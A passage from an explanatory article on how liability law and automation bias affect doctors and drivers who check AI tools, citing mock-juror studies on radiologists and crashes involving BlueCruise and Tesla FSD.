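More marks also take more time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the NHS readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. If a hospital lowered the threshold until the software missed almost nothing, readers would have less time for each case and more reason to ignore the marks. Drivers can turn warnings off entirely, as some do with speed assistance, but then they lose the correct ones too.

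### Who gets the blame

Doctors who can overrule the software may still hesitate if doing so puts them at legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research on this risk by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, first published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports most of the brain bleed results.

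| What the jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| The software missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The software missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The software found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the software had found the cancer. These jurors read a short description and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so real verdicts could differ. The study also didn't measure whether doctors change their behaviour in response.

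If they do, the effect will be stronger for flags than for all-clears. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag faces a much higher risk of losing in court, so the safe choice is to order another scan. That should lead to fewer dismissed tumours but more unnecessary tests, which is the "defensive medicine" that worries Bernstein. The law gives radiologists far less reason to question an all-clear, even though misses are the errors that readers already find hardest to catch. Agreeing with software that missed the bleed even helped the radiologist slightly, compared with having no software.

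Reading the scan twice appears to help in court as well as in the clinic. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which two radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion. Nearly 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the software flagged it, compared with 53% for the one who read it both before and after seeing the flag. Reading the scan twice takes longer, however, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

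In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product is used as intended but harms a patient. It wants the manufacturer held responsible, or a hospital that makes doctors use the product. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) also describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company can use the human check as a legal defence without showing that the check works.

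Shielding doctors completely is meant to make checking the software fairer to them, but it could also weaken that check. Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. Protecting doctors who record their own reading before they see the software's would make more sense, because it rewards the behaviour that catches errors.

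Drivers have no comparable protection. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending. Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. The system's failure to brake is compatible with both positions, since it may have been within the system's design limits. A driver's intervention can also cause a crash. 55KRC's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026) describes a death in Texas after a driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing both him and Tesla.

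Legal responsibility gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but the field studies suggest that it doesn't keep their eyes on the road, and it doesn't lengthen the 1.4 seconds they have to brake. The manufacturer controls how closely the car monitors the driver and how early it warns them. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB asked for better detection of distracted drivers and for federal performance standards. It also asked for rules on recording crash data, because no federal rule requires these systems to keep data showing what the car detected and when the driver responded.
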